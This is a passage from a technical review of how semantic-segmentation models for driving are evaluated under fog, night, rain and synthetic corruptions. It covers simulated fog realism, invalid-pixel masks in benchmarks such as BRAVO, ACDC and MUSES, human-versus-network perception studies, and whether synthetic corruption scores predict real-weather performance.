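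Denser simulated fog was less useful for training. At visibilities of 100 and 50 metres, Hahner and colleagues sometimes got worse results than with no fog training at all. Sakaridis and colleagues had found a milder effect on Foggy Driving, where Dilation10 scored 37.8 percent after training at β = 0.01 and 36.1 percent at β = 0.02. They attributed the difference to the mostly light fog in that test set. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because light simulated fog also worked best on the dense fog of Foggy Zurich. Missing sensor noise may contribute. Clean labels may too, because dense fog hides many labelled objects completely, and training on those pixels teaches a network to predict labels without visible evidence.

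### A larger test on ACDC

In 2021 Sakaridis and colleagues tested several of these models on ACDC's foggy images. All the networks in this table are versions of RefineNet, and the scores are mIoU in percent.

| Training | ACDC fog |
|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes images | 46.4 |
| Simulated fog added | 45.6 |
| Simulated and unlabelled real fog added | 51.2 |
| Adapted to night, no fog (DMAda) | 50.7 |
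| Adapted to night, no fog (GCMA) | 52.4 |
| Adapted to night, no fog (MGCDA) | 45.9 |
| Labelled foggy images from ACDC | 63.6 |

Simulated fog on its own lowered the score on ACDC by 0.8 points, although it had raised the score on Foggy Driving by 2. ACDC is the more reliable test because it has 500 foggy test images with fine labels, about fifteen times as many as Foggy Driving.

Adding real fog brought a clear gain, but two of the three models adapted to night did about as well without any training on fog. This suggests that the gain came from exposure to real images in difficult conditions rather than from fog in particular. A matching camera may also have helped, since Foggy Zurich and ACDC were both filmed in Switzerland with a GoPro Hero 5. Training on simulated fog fell short of the 63.6 percent reached with labelled foggy images.

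### Simulators of 2025 and 2026

Recent simulators have improved the depth, colour and distribution of the fog more than the noise. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents Clear2Fog, which estimates depth from a single photograph, so it works on datasets without stereo images and covers distant regions that a lidar can't reach. It sets the atmospheric light to a neutral grey to avoid coloured fog, and keeps the light's brightness within a range taken from more than 2,000 real foggy images.

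Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people 20 pairs of images, and in 93 percent of the comparisons the participants found Clear2Fog more realistic than Multifog KITTI, an older simulated dataset. However, the choice of dataset for pre-training made no significant difference to object detectors' scores after fine-tuning on real fog. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge realism by overall colour and consistency, while detectors use features that help to recognise objects.

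They also tested detectors on 1,140 real foggy images without any fine-tuning on real fog. A detector trained on clear images reached an mAP of 6.5 percent, compared with 6.3 and 5.9 percent for two trained on simulated fog. The detector trained on clear images had done noticeably worse in simulated fog, so the benefit of training on simulated fog did not carry over to real fog. Training on simulated fog before real fog did help a little when the learning rate was ten times the default, raising the mAP from 25.5 percent to as much as 26.1 with Clear2Fog and 26.7 with Multifog KITTI. At the default rate, it lowered the mAP.

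Other work simulates fog of uneven density. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) keeps the same blending formula but varies the attenuation coefficient, β, across the image with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, at six scales. The coefficient's average stays within 5 percent of the chosen value. Uneven fog makes a single visibility figure less informative. If β averages 0.02 but ranges from 0.01 to 0.03, an object 100 metres away keeps 37 percent of its contrast where β is lowest and 5 percent where it is highest. *Fog-FWL* (2026) places patches of fog in front of objects and calculates how light scatters repeatedly inside them, but it simulates lidar, not cameras.

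Neither Mohamed and Huang nor Panwar and colleagues describe adding sensor noise to the foggy camera image, though it would be simple to do after the blend. Panwar and colleagues add noise to their lidar data, but for camera images they use the pipeline from Foggy Synscapes.

*FogDrive* also contains labels that no camera image could support. It annotates vehicles up to 100 metres away and keeps the same boxes when visibility is 50 metres. In fog that dense, transmission at 100 metres is 0.0025, which would shrink even the largest possible contrast from 255 grey levels to 0.6, and the pedestrian's from 60 to 0.15. Rounding then removes nearly all the contrast a network could have amplified. The box may still be a fair target for a model that also receives the radar data, since fog hardly affects radar. For a camera-only model, the transmission map that dimmed the car could also mark it as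 hidden.

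## Synthetic tests that leave out unreadable pixels

A program that adds fog or flare to a photograph computes exactly how much it changes each pixel. Researchers could use those numbers to generate an invalid mask without annotators, then score models against the clean labels of the remaining pixels. The test would still use a controlled scene and need no new labels, but models would no longer lose points for objects that the corruption had erased.

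The BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation models, scores some of its synthetic images in roughly this way. The French laboratory valeo.ai organised it in 2024 for a workshop on uncertainty in computer vision, and it attracted nearly 100 submissions. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*.

### What BRAVO tests

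BRAVO has six sets of images. Two contain real photographs: ACDC, with its fog, night, rain and snow, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, which shows objects rarely found on a road. The other four are altered copies of Cityscapes validation images:

- 500 images with raindrops on the lens
- 308 images with light flares
- 329 images with random backgrounds for the road and sidewalk
- 656 images with an added object from one of 26 classes that Cityscapes models don't learn.

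Teams could train on Cityscapes alone or on a mix of seven permitted datasets. The next edition, UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), kept the same six sets and added a track for models trained only on synthetic data.

For each image, a team submits a class and a confidence for every pixel. BRAVO then computes mIoU and five measures of confidence only on valid pixels, those not affected by "extreme uncertainty". For example, it excludes the brightest part of a flare, where the image is white whatever lies behind it, but keeps the fainter parts. Dropping a whole severity level, as researchers do with noise on Cityscapes-C, can't separate readable from unreadable pixels within an image.

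Vu and colleagues don't explain how bright a flare must be for its pixels to be invalid, or whether any pixels behind raindrops are invalid. They also don't say whether they use ACDC's own invalid masks. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the competition's web page, lets teams download the ACDC images from ACDC's website, but that doesn't show which pixels the organisers score. This matters because 8.2 percent of ACDC's labelled pixels are invalid. If BRAVO scores them, a model loses points for missing a pedestrian in real darkness but not one behind a synthetic flare.

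### Two meanings of "invalid"

In BRAVO, a pixel is also invalid if an unknown object covers it. The pixels of a sofa on the road in bright daylight are invalid, although anyone can see what it is. Dark Zurich's annotators would have marked them as valid, because they could tell that the sofa belonged to none of the 19 classes.

BRAVO uses the two kinds of invalid pixel differently. On the two sets with unknown objects, it tests whether models are less confident on those objects than elsewhere. It has no such test for the flares and excludes their brightest pixels from the score. A model that labels the white centre of a flare "road" with full confidence therefore gets the same result as one that reports low confidence there. This removes the unfair penalty but does not reward justified low confidence, which UIoU and AUIoU were designed to do.

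### What the separate scores revealed

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) won the Cityscapes-only track and describe their entry in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They started from DINOv2, a vision model already pre-trained on a very large collection of images, and fine-tuned it on Cityscapes. They tried several model sizes and two decoders, a single linear layer and Mask2Former, for turning image features into class labels.

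The table shows some of their results in percent. "Errors accepted" is the share of pixels the model labels wrongly that still pass a confidence threshold set to keep 95 percent of correctly labelled pixels. "False alarms" is the share of ordinary pixels the model flags when its threshold is set to flag 95 percent of unknown-object pixels. Lower is better for both.

| Model | mIoU | Errors accepted | False alarms |
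|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 63.6 | 4.5 |
| DINOv2 giant, linear | 77.6 | 37.6 | 15.3 |
| DINOv2 large, linear | 75.9 | 37.8 | 15.0 |
| DINOv2 small, linear | 66.5 | 44.3 | 20.2 |
| DeiT III small, linear | 44.9 | 54.2 | 38.6 |

The model with the highest mIoU produced confidence scores that were poor at identifying its errors. A driving system that discarded the least confident pixels would still accept nearly two thirds of the model's mistakes, compared with 38 percent for the same backbone with a linear decoder. Yet this model was the best of the group at detecting unknown objects. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that Mask2Former chooses the right class well but estimates its confidence less well, at least when used without adjustments.

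Excluding the flare centres makes these results easier to interpret. If the unreadable pixels had counted, some of the accepted errors might have been guesses that no model could have got right. Without them, more of the difference must come from the models. The same is true of the 21.6-point mIoU gap between the two small models, which share a decoder type and fine-tuning data but differ in pre-training.

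One of BRAVO's measures, which uses a precision-recall curve to show how well low confidence picks out wrong pixels, needs more careful interpretation. The top model scores 23.2 percent and DeiT III scores 54.7 percent, but DeiT III makes far more errors, and a random ranking scores about as high as the share of pixels that are wrong. Kerssies and colleagues also suspect that accurate models score lower because their errors are rare. Their comparison of the two decoders is fairer because the accuracy is almost equal, and the linear decoder scores 39.3 percent in that comparison.

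Across all submissions, the semantic score, which combines mIoU with the five confidence measures, had almost no correlation with the score for unknown objects (R = −0.05). Teams had to use the same confidence map for both, and some designed theirs mainly for one purpose, so this result doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated in general. PixOOD, for example, derives its confidence from a detector for unknown objects. Its basic version scored 79.1 for unknown objects and 40.4 on the semantic score. PhyFea, which retrains a network to respect physical constraints, scored 22.5 for unknown objects and 66.3 on the semantic score.

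BRAVO's official ranking partly undoes the separation. It combines the semantic measures using a harmonic mean, which is pulled strongly towards the lowest value, and then combines the result with the unknown-object score in the same way. The first mean gives DeiT III a semantic score of 62.8 and SegFormer-B5 a score of 45.3, although SegFormer-B5's mIoU is 22.5 points higher. An engineer who needs correct labels would learn more from the individual measures than from the combined score.

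Vu and colleagues also correlated models' summary scores across the image sets. Scores on synthetic flares correlated strongly with scores on ACDC's rain (0.94), fog (0.92) and snow (0.90) images, but less with scores on its night images (0.75). Scores on synthetic raindrops had a correlation of only 0.80 with scores on real rain, while random backgrounds, which don't imitate weather, reached 0.94. The correlations therefore seem to reflect how good the models are in general more than how closely a corruption resembles the weather.

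### Checking whole images in Cityscape-Adverse

Besides masking unfair targets, researchers can discard the images that contain them. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) inspected the synthetic images they made for *Cityscape-Adverse* and discarded the bad ones. They used CosXLEdit, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "change the weather to rainy". A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step, so it redraws the street instead of applying a fixed formula to each pixel. It can add wet reflections or lit street lamps, but it can also delete a pedestrian or insert a tree.

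The researchers made eight versions of each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images and kept the original labels. They then checked every image by eye for credibility (rain, for instance, had to look like rain) and semantic consistency (the edit could not move objects or add new ones that would make the labels wrong). They gave priority to consistency and kept images with odd colours as long as a person could easily recognise the main objects.

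They rejected 80 of the 4,000 images, or 2 percent. The table shows the distribution of rejections and the average mIoU of six networks trained on the original Cityscapes.

| Version | Rejected | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.8 |
| Spring | 7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 22 | 69.0 |
| Dawn | 0 | 67.3 |
| Rain | 5 | 66.3 |
| Autumn | 34 | 63.2 |
| Night | 0 | 61.7 |
| Sunny | 0 | 55.6 |
| Snow | 12 | 41.8 |

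In some rejected autumn images, new trees appeared on top of buildings or in the sky. One rejected spring image had a flower garden in place of the road. In fog images, parts of a person sometimes turned into mist while the rest stayed sharp, and some winter images were missing parts of people's bodies. Images in which people had only turned orange were acceptable.

Suryanto and colleagues had to discard the whole image containing the half-vanished pedestrian, including all the cars and buildings that were still correct. With a mask, they could have excluded just the missing part of the person. An image that passes this check may still contain small regions that nobody can read, because the reviewers asked whether the main objects were recognisable, not whether every labelled pixel was. Reviewers presumably also have to compare the edit with the original to check that nothing has moved. A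 reviewer who knows where a distant pedestrian stood will find the faint remains more easily than someone who sees only the edited image. ACDC avoids this problem by having annotators draft their labels before they see the clear photograph.

The snow results show why checking each region would be useful. The average IoU for terrain fell from 64.8 to 5.4 percent. The edits piled snow on grassy areas, which may have hidden the evidence that those areas were terrain, but a low score alone doesn't prove this. On the same snow images, DeepLabV3+ scored 22.3 percent mIoU overall and Mask2Former scored 62.8, which suggests that much of DeepLabV3+'s low score came from the model rather than from unreadable pixels.

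The networks lost 23.2 points on the sunny images, more than on the night images, and their IoU for sky fell from 94.9 to 68.1 percent. Sunshine hides little, and the networks had been trained on daytime photographs, so something other than poor visibility must have caused much of this loss. The editing model may have changed textures in ways that reviewers didn't notice or didn't mind. If so, it may have done the same in the night and fog images, and the scores on those images can't be attributed to darkness or fog alone. A useful control would be to instruct the editing model to leave the scene as it is.

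Suryanto and colleagues didn't check the 23,800 images they generated for training. At the same rejection rates, about 476 of them would have failed. A few wrong labels matter less in training than in a test, but checking by hand quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows.

### A mask for simulated fog

Simulated fog is much easier to mask than a diffusion edit, because the program already calculates the transmission t at every pixel. The simplest rule is to mark a pixel as invalid if

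t(x) < 0.05.

With uniform fog, this happens exactly when the object is farther than the meteorological optical range. In Foggy Cityscapes, the mask would cover everything beyond about 600 metres at β = 0.005 and about 150 metres at β = 0.02. If the fog is uneven, the rule still works, but distance alone no longer determines which pixels are invalid.

Panwar and colleagues reason similarly about *FogDrive*. They describe vehicles between 50 and 100 metres away as "unresolvable" when visibility is 50 metres, and use this to explain why detection gets worse in dense fog. But they keep the boxes around those vehicles. They already filter out hidden vehicles by giving a vehicle a box only if at least five simulated lidar points hit it. That filter ignores the fog, so adding the transmission rule to it would be a small change.

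Panwar and colleagues' results suggest that such a mask would remove only a small part of the drop. A detector trained on clear images scored 69.2 percent mAP in clear weather and 27.2 percent in dense fog. When they trained the same detector on dense fog, it scored 64.7 percent there, so most of the 42-point loss was avoidable. Hidden vehicles could account for more than the remaining 4.5 points, because fog also removes distracting backgrounds, which can offset some of the loss. In moderate fog, a detector trained on that fog scored 71.6 percent, slightly better than in clear weather.

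Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog program also identifies pixels that could be masked. It selects all pixels more than 1,000 metres away, on the grounds that fog of any severity hides them completely, but uses them only to find the colour of the fog. All images inherit the original boxes, even at a visibility of 50 metres.

A mask based on transmission is only as accurate as the distances used to compute it. Hahner and colleagues had exact depth for Synscapes, but depth estimated from photographs is less reliable. Mohamed and Huang tested their depth model on KITTI, a real driving dataset, and found that about 81 percent of its estimates were within 25 percent of the true value. At a visibility of 100 metres, errors of up to 25 percent could put the edge of the mask anywhere from about 80 to 130 metres away.

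### What the 5 percent rule misses

The rule measures the fraction of an object's contrast that survives, but whether anyone can see the object depends on its original contrast. Three objects in fog with 150 metres of visibility illustrate this. Each is darker or lighter than the wall just behind it by a different number of grey levels.

| Contrast in the clear image | Contrast left at 150 m | Distance at which one grey level is left |
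|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 0.5 levels | 115 m |
| 60 levels | 3 levels | 205 m |
| 200 levels | 10 levels | 265 m |

The first object has almost disappeared before it reaches the edge of the mask. The third still differs from the wall by 10 levels when the rule marks it invalid.

Size matters too, because a large shape stands out from the noise better than a small one. If C is the clear contrast, n the number of pixels the object covers and σ the noise in each pixel, a better rule could mark the object as invalid when

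C · t · √n / σ < k.

For the coat in the middle row, with noise of 2 grey levels, the left side is 3 at a size of 4 pixels and 30 at 400 pixels, even though the transmission is 0.05 in both cases. Researchers would have to choose k by asking people to label a sample of the foggy images. Even then, the formula would indicate only whether a grey shape is visible, not whether it is a pedestrian or a post.

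The noise in the formula also has to match the noise in the image. Standard simulated fog dims the camera's noise along with the scene, so a mask designed for human eyes would exclude pixels that still contain evidence a network could use. The mask would match the image better if researchers added realistic sensor noise after the fog.

The rule always marks sky as invalid, because sky has no measurable distance and so its transmission is zero in any fog. But people and networks can usually recognize the pale area above the rooftops as sky. Masking all of it would also leave no pixels from which to calculate recall for sky, which is one of the 19 classes. Researchers would have to exempt sky from the rule or leave the class out of the average.

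Context can help with nearer objects as well. *Let's Get Dirty*, a 2019 paper on dirty camera lenses, used a generative network to add synthetic dirt to images but kept the labels of the scene behind it, so that a segmentation model would learn to fill in the covered areas from their surroundings. Training on these images limited the model's degradation on dirty images to 16.1 percent. A mask would have removed the pixels the model was meant to learn from, so a pixel that is unsuitable for a test may still be useful for training.

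Similar rules are possible for other corruptions. Some researchers paste a blank rectangle over Cityscapes images, and the area it covers can serve as the mask. For snow, the program could mark every pixel that a flake turns pure white. *ROSE-SAM3* darkens a fixed ellipse to imitate a shadow, so the position of every affected pixel is known, although a mild shadow makes none of them unreadable. For blur, the program could compare the width of each labelled object with the size of the blurring disc. Diffusion edits don't allow a similar rule, because no formula specifies which parts of the original scene survived.

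Researchers who simulate fog could also avoid a fixed cut-off by reporting mIoU separately for different ranges of transmission, such as above 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.05, and below 0.05. At 150 metres of visibility, these boundaries correspond to distances of about 35, 80 and 150 metres from the camera. Distant objects are harder to recognise even in clear weather, so each range needs a comparison with the same pixels in the clear photograph. Synthetic fog makes this easy because the clear and foggy images share the same labels. The results would show how quickly a model's accuracy falls as transmission decreases, and readers could choose their own cut-off.

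## Is a label a fair target where people cannot see the object?

Masks take work to produce, whether annotators draw them or a fog program computes them. That work is worthwhile only if models should be evaluated differently at pixels that people can't read. Critics of using clean labels without masks support different evaluation, while defenders argue that a network may infer or even detect what a person can't.

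### A ceiling that nobody knows

The best a model can do at any pixel is to choose the most probable class given the image x. Its chance of being right is then

max over classes c of P(c | x).

In a clear photograph, the probability of the most likely label is close to 1 almost everywhere. In the black patches from the first section, where 19 out of 20 contain only sidewalk, it is 0.95. The average of this probability over a test set is the highest accuracy that any model can expect to reach. Nobody can calculate this limit for real images because the true probabilities are unknown. A model that scores 60 percent in heavy snow may therefore have a lot of room for improvement or almost none.

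The ceiling can be much lower for mIoU than for accuracy. Suppose a test consists of 20 such patches of equal size, one hiding a pedestrian and the rest hiding sidewalk. A model that always predicts "sidewalk" is right on 95 percent of the pixels. Its IoU is 95 percent for sidewalk but 0 for person, so its mIoU is 47.5 percent. No model could do much better except by luck, since nothing in the images indicates which patch hides the pedestrian.

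Defenders of clean labels can reply that all models face the same upper limit on their scores, and that a low score is poor evidence that a model has reached it. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes how to collect rainy pictures indoors by photographing Cityscapes images on a monitor. DeepLabv3+, trained on the original Cityscapes, scored 71 percent mIoU on the dry photographs and 18 percent on the rainy ones. After another network removed the rain from the photographs, the same DeepLabv3+ scored 63 percent.

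About 85 percent of the score lost to rain was therefore recoverable from the rainy pictures. The second network may have filled in some hidden areas from their surroundings, so the result doesn't prove that every object was visible through the rain.

### The range that people tolerate

Since nobody can calculate the ceiling, researchers can use human performance as a benchmark instead. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a requirement for safety-critical vision systems. If a change to an image does not affect people's performance, it should not affect the system's either.

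To apply this, they first need a measure of how much an image has changed. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives, and define the visual change as

Δ = 1 − VIF.

A change that people can't notice, or that improves the image, counts as 0.

Hu and colleagues then showed original and altered photographs to about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant decided whether it contained a car. The study covered eight kinds of alteration, with 1,000 altered images for each and five answers per image. They grouped the answers by Δ and used a statistical test to find the Δ at which people's accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. Changes up to that Δ make up the tolerated range.

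They tested four of the alterations on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, whose images have a much lower resolution. The table shows the largest Δ that people tolerated.

| Alteration | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated less change in the low-resolution images, and Hu and colleagues warn against reusing a threshold on a different kind of image. A threshold for spotting cars in ordinary photographs is probably a poor guide to whether people can spot a distant pedestrian a few pixels tall.

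None of the 13 models they tested met the requirement with 95 percent confidence. On ImageNet the shortfalls were tiny. For instance, ResNet50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.5 to 99.1 percent within the tolerated range of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 one model lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

The study also partly supports tests that use common corruptions. On ImageNet, the standard noise, defocus blur and frost corruptions cover a narrower range than people tolerated, and only the brightness changes exceed it. The worry that high severity levels make images unreadable therefore seems exaggerated for recognising a car, but it may be justified for outlining everything in a street.

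An invalid mask applies much the same idea to each pixel, but the annotators have far more time. MUSES annotators spent about 2.3 hours per image on average on the first stage, including review. They could presumably make out many details that someone would miss in 200 milliseconds, so a mask excludes fewer of a model's errors than a threshold based on a glance would.

Hu and colleagues describe their requirement as a minimum. A model should not fail within the tolerated range, but failures outside it are not necessarily acceptable. Their definition also covers segmentation, with performance measured by IoU, but they tested only image classification.

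### Whether networks see more than people

If networks can recognize objects in images where people can't, a mask based on human sight leaves too many pixels out of the score. Two studies of object recognition reached different results on whether networks can do this.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on images with 14 common corruptions, at levels ranging from no corruption to complete loss of visual information. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. No network matched people over the whole range, though a few slightly outperformed them at particular levels of corruption.

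Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Their 19 participants had 2.5 seconds per image, worked in a controlled laboratory and could earn a bonus for good results. They chose distortions stranger than noise or blur because models trained on web images have already seen many examples of the common corruptions. One distortion covers the image with geometric shapes, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines.

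The studies differ in too many ways to show why their results diverge. But the second shows that human sight doesn't always limit what a model can recognise. Li and colleagues also tuned the strongest version of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than chance, and they still kept the labels. If they had scored only the images that people recognised, no model could have outperformed people on their test. Similarly, researchers who score only valid pixels in driving scenes cannot discover that a network segments the dark parts of an image better than an annotator does.

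Both studies asked people to name the main object in a photograph. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study in which people and networks label the same pixels in corrupted street scenes.

The MUSES annotation process gives another reason to doubt that invalid pixels contain no information. In stage 2, annotators could look at enhanced versions of the original image. Enhancement only recalculates the existing pixel values, so it can't add information about the street. If an annotator recognised a parked car only after brightening the picture, the evidence was already in the camera image, and a network could have used it. The difficulty map doesn't record which aid the annotator needed, so these pixels count as difficult in class, just like those the annotator could identify only with lidar. Brödermann and colleagues treat the uncertainty at both kinds of pixel as irreducible for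 a camera-only model, which is too strong for the ones that enhancement made readable.

An image darkened in simulation can keep information that people cannot see. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* makes its low-light images with gamma correction, which raises each brightness value to a power. Suppose the power is 3, and a coat and the wall behind it have brightnesses of 0.15 and 0.25. These become 0.003 and 0.016, or 1 and 4 on a 0-255 scale. Both would look black on most screens, but a network could tell them apart if the noise added afterwards were weak enough. The paper's blank rectangles are a much clearer case for a mask, because no enhancement can bring back what they cover.

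### What the surroundings give away

A network can sometimes infer the right class from the surroundings even when a blank rectangle hides the object. Defenders of clean labels can argue that this use of context is part of understanding a scene, so a test should reward it.

In *Vanishing-Point-Guided Video Semantic Segmentation of Driving Scenes*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of how much context helps. They calculated IoU on only the invalid pixels of ACDC's 406 validation images. SegFormer-B3 scored 75.4 percent mIoU on all labelled pixels and 38.4 percent on the invalid ones. The table shows IoU on invalid pixels in five classes for SegFormer-B3 and for VPSeg, their own network, which also uses earlier video frames.

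| Class | SegFormer-B3 | VPSeg |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Road | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Person | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| Traffic sign | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| Rider | 19.0 | 32.8 |

Sky and road labels are reasonable targets even where annotators could not see the sky or road in the image, because the surrounding context largely predicts them. Context helps much less with a rider, who could be almost anywhere on the road or absent. It therefore gives the least support for using labels of the objects that a car most needs to detect.

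These figures don't measure visibility alone. Riders are hard to segment in general. DeepLabv3+ scores 36.0 percent for them on the whole ACDC test set, where Sakaridis and colleagues report 95.9 percent for sky. IoU also tends to be higher for classes that cover a large share of the pixels.

The IoU of 48 percent for people is surprisingly high, since the surroundings alone could hardly reveal a pedestrian's outline that well. Some of these pedestrians were probably partly visible, for instance with only their legs in shadow. Others may have been faint shapes that cautious annotators left blank. In either case, the network would have had some visual evidence of the person in the region marked "invalid".

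VPSeg's higher scores suggest that some of the missing evidence is in earlier frames. It beat SegFormer by 2.1 points on all labelled pixels and by 3.1 points on the invalid ones. ACDC's annotators used the video to label these pixels, so the labels are a fairer target for a model that also receives it. But video doesn't always help. CFFM, another video network with the same backbone as SegFormer, scored half a point lower than SegFormer on the invalid pixels.

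### The pedestrian is there anyway

When testing the safety of the whole car, it makes sense to keep the true label even where the camera image looks empty, because the car's makers can add sensors, fit better headlights or lower its speed at night.

Results from MUSES show how much other sensors can help. Brödermann and colleagues trained Mask2Former on camera images alone and on camera images combined with lidar, radar and event-camera data. The table gives panoptic quality (PQ) in percent.

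| Input | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 49.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| All four sensors | 54.1 | 49.7 | 53.6 |

The extra sensors raised the score by 10.3 points at night and 4.7 by day. A label can be a fair target for the model with all four sensors even if it is unfair for the camera-only model.

The safety argument is weaker for a camera-only model tested with mIoU. In the example of the 20 black patches, a model can find the hidden pedestrian reliably only by labelling every patch "person". Its IoU would then be 5 percent for person and 0 for sidewalk, giving an mIoU of 2.5 percent, compared with 47.5 percent if it labelled every patch "sidewalk". The model therefore scores best by ignoring hidden pedestrians, even though the clean label was meant to make the test stricter about missing them. Plain mIoU also gives no credit for warning of a one-in-twenty chance of hitting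 someone, which would make a careful driver slow down.

### What happens when the pixels are left out

Leaving unreadable pixels blank makes a test easier. Brödermann and colleagues trained Mask2Former on the final MUSES labels and tested it against the labels from each stage. On the same images, the same model scored 58.0 percent PQ against the stage 1 labels and 46.9 percent against the fuller stage 2 labels.

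A simplified calculation shows how added labels can have such an effect. Suppose the stage 1 labels contain 100 objects, and the model finds 60 of them with an average overlap of 0.8 and no false alarms. Its PQ is

(60 × 0.8) / (60 + ½ × 40) = 60 percent.

Stage 2 adds 50 objects that were hard to see, and the model finds 10 of them equally well. The PQ falls to

(70 × 0.8) / (70 + ½ × 80) = 51 percent.

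If the model had found 30 of the 50 new objects, the same proportion as before, its score would have stayed at 60 percent. So the drop on MUSES indicates that the model does worse on what the annotators added or changed in stage 2. The drop doesn't show whether the camera image lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

Leaving pixels out also distorts comparisons between weather conditions. In MUSES, the extra material increased the labelled area most in fog and at night. A test with only stage 1 labels would therefore leave out the most pixels in those conditions, and could make a model look less affected by them than it is.

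### Two models and one overall score

Including the pixels without marking them causes a different problem, because a single score combines two abilities. The table compares two imaginary models on the original Dark Zurich test set, where 20.8 percent of the labelled pixels are invalid. For simplicity, it uses the percentage of correctly labelled pixels instead of mIoU.

| | Valid pixels | Invalid pixels | All labelled pixels |
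|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 81.7 |
| Model B | 92 | 40 | 81.2 |

Model A has the higher overall score, although model B is better wherever people can see what is there. Without a mask, a researcher would see only the last column. If the annotators had left the invalid pixels blank, the researcher would see only the first column and would not know that A does better in the dark.

The overall ranking also depends on the share of invalid pixels in the test set. Model A scores higher only if that share is more than a sixth. In ACDC it is 8.2 percent, so with the same accuracies model B would score higher, with 87.7 percent to model A's 86.7 percent.

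An engineer choosing between them would still need results for each class. A's advantage on invalid pixels would matter little for driving if it came from guessing that the top of the image is sky. If it came from finding more people in the shadows, it could justify a loss of 2 points elsewhere.

Real networks seem to differ less sharply than A and B. Guo and colleagues list 14 models with their mIoU on all labelled pixels of ACDC and on the invalid ones. In 83 of the 91 possible pairs, the same model scores higher on both measures. In most of the other eight, the scores are close. DeepLabv3+, for example, scores 72.8 percent overall against PSPNet's 72.3, but 36.3 percent against 37.3 on the invalid pixels.

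Some of this agreement arises because the overall score includes the invalid pixels. Comparing valid with invalid pixels would avoid this overlap, but Guo and colleagues don't report mIoU on valid pixels alone. It can't be calculated from their percentages, because IoU depends on the number of pixels each percentage represents. No other published comparison appears to give both figures, so it is unclear how often the best network in valid regions is also the best in invalid ones.

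## Do scores on synthetic corruptions predict scores in real weather?

Even with unfair labels, corrupted Cityscapes images could show which models best segment a real foggy street. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of Cityscapes-trained networks on corrupted images and on ACDC.

### The same networks on both kinds of image

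The corrupted images were Cityscapes validation images with the 15 common corruptions applied at severity level 3. The networks range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). The paper doesn't give the total number of networks, but it lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, some of them twice because the researchers ran them at two crop sizes.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the two sets of mIoU scores using the Pearson correlation. This correlation is 1 if the models' scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.

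| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | ACDC snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | ACDC fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | ACDC fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | ACDC night | 0.270 |

A model's worst score over the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, so ACDC's rain images have no counterpart in the table.

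The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones in "relative analysis", and that the community therefore doesn't need to photograph the real conditions. Elsewhere they qualify this, writing that synthetic corruptions are "not universally reliable across all corruption types" and naming fog and brightness as the weak cases.

With so few models, the correlations are imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.759, from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The models are not independent (six are SegFormers that differ only in size), so the true uncertainty is larger. The data support the claim that synthetic snow predicts better than synthetic fog, but they don't show whether standard fog predicts anything.

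The low figure for night is weak evidence about synthetic darkness, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The researchers also say that this corruption models night poorly.

More surprisingly, scores on synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did. The frost corruption lays a picture of ice over the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may be moderately similar to fog for a network. Another possible reason is that standard synthetic fog is too mild to separate the models. It lowered the score of the modified SegFormer of Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues by only 4 points, compared with almost 29 for frost.

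### Clean accuracy as a rival explanation

Good models tend to do well on every test, so two scores can be correlated without one test resembling the other. Suppose that accuracy on clean images had a correlation of 0.87 with the synthetic score and also with the ACDC score. That alone would produce a correlation of

0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76

between the two, which is the headline result. The corrupted images would then add nothing that an engineer couldn't learn from the ordinary Cityscapes score. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean accuracy predicts ACDC scores, so their study can't rule this out.

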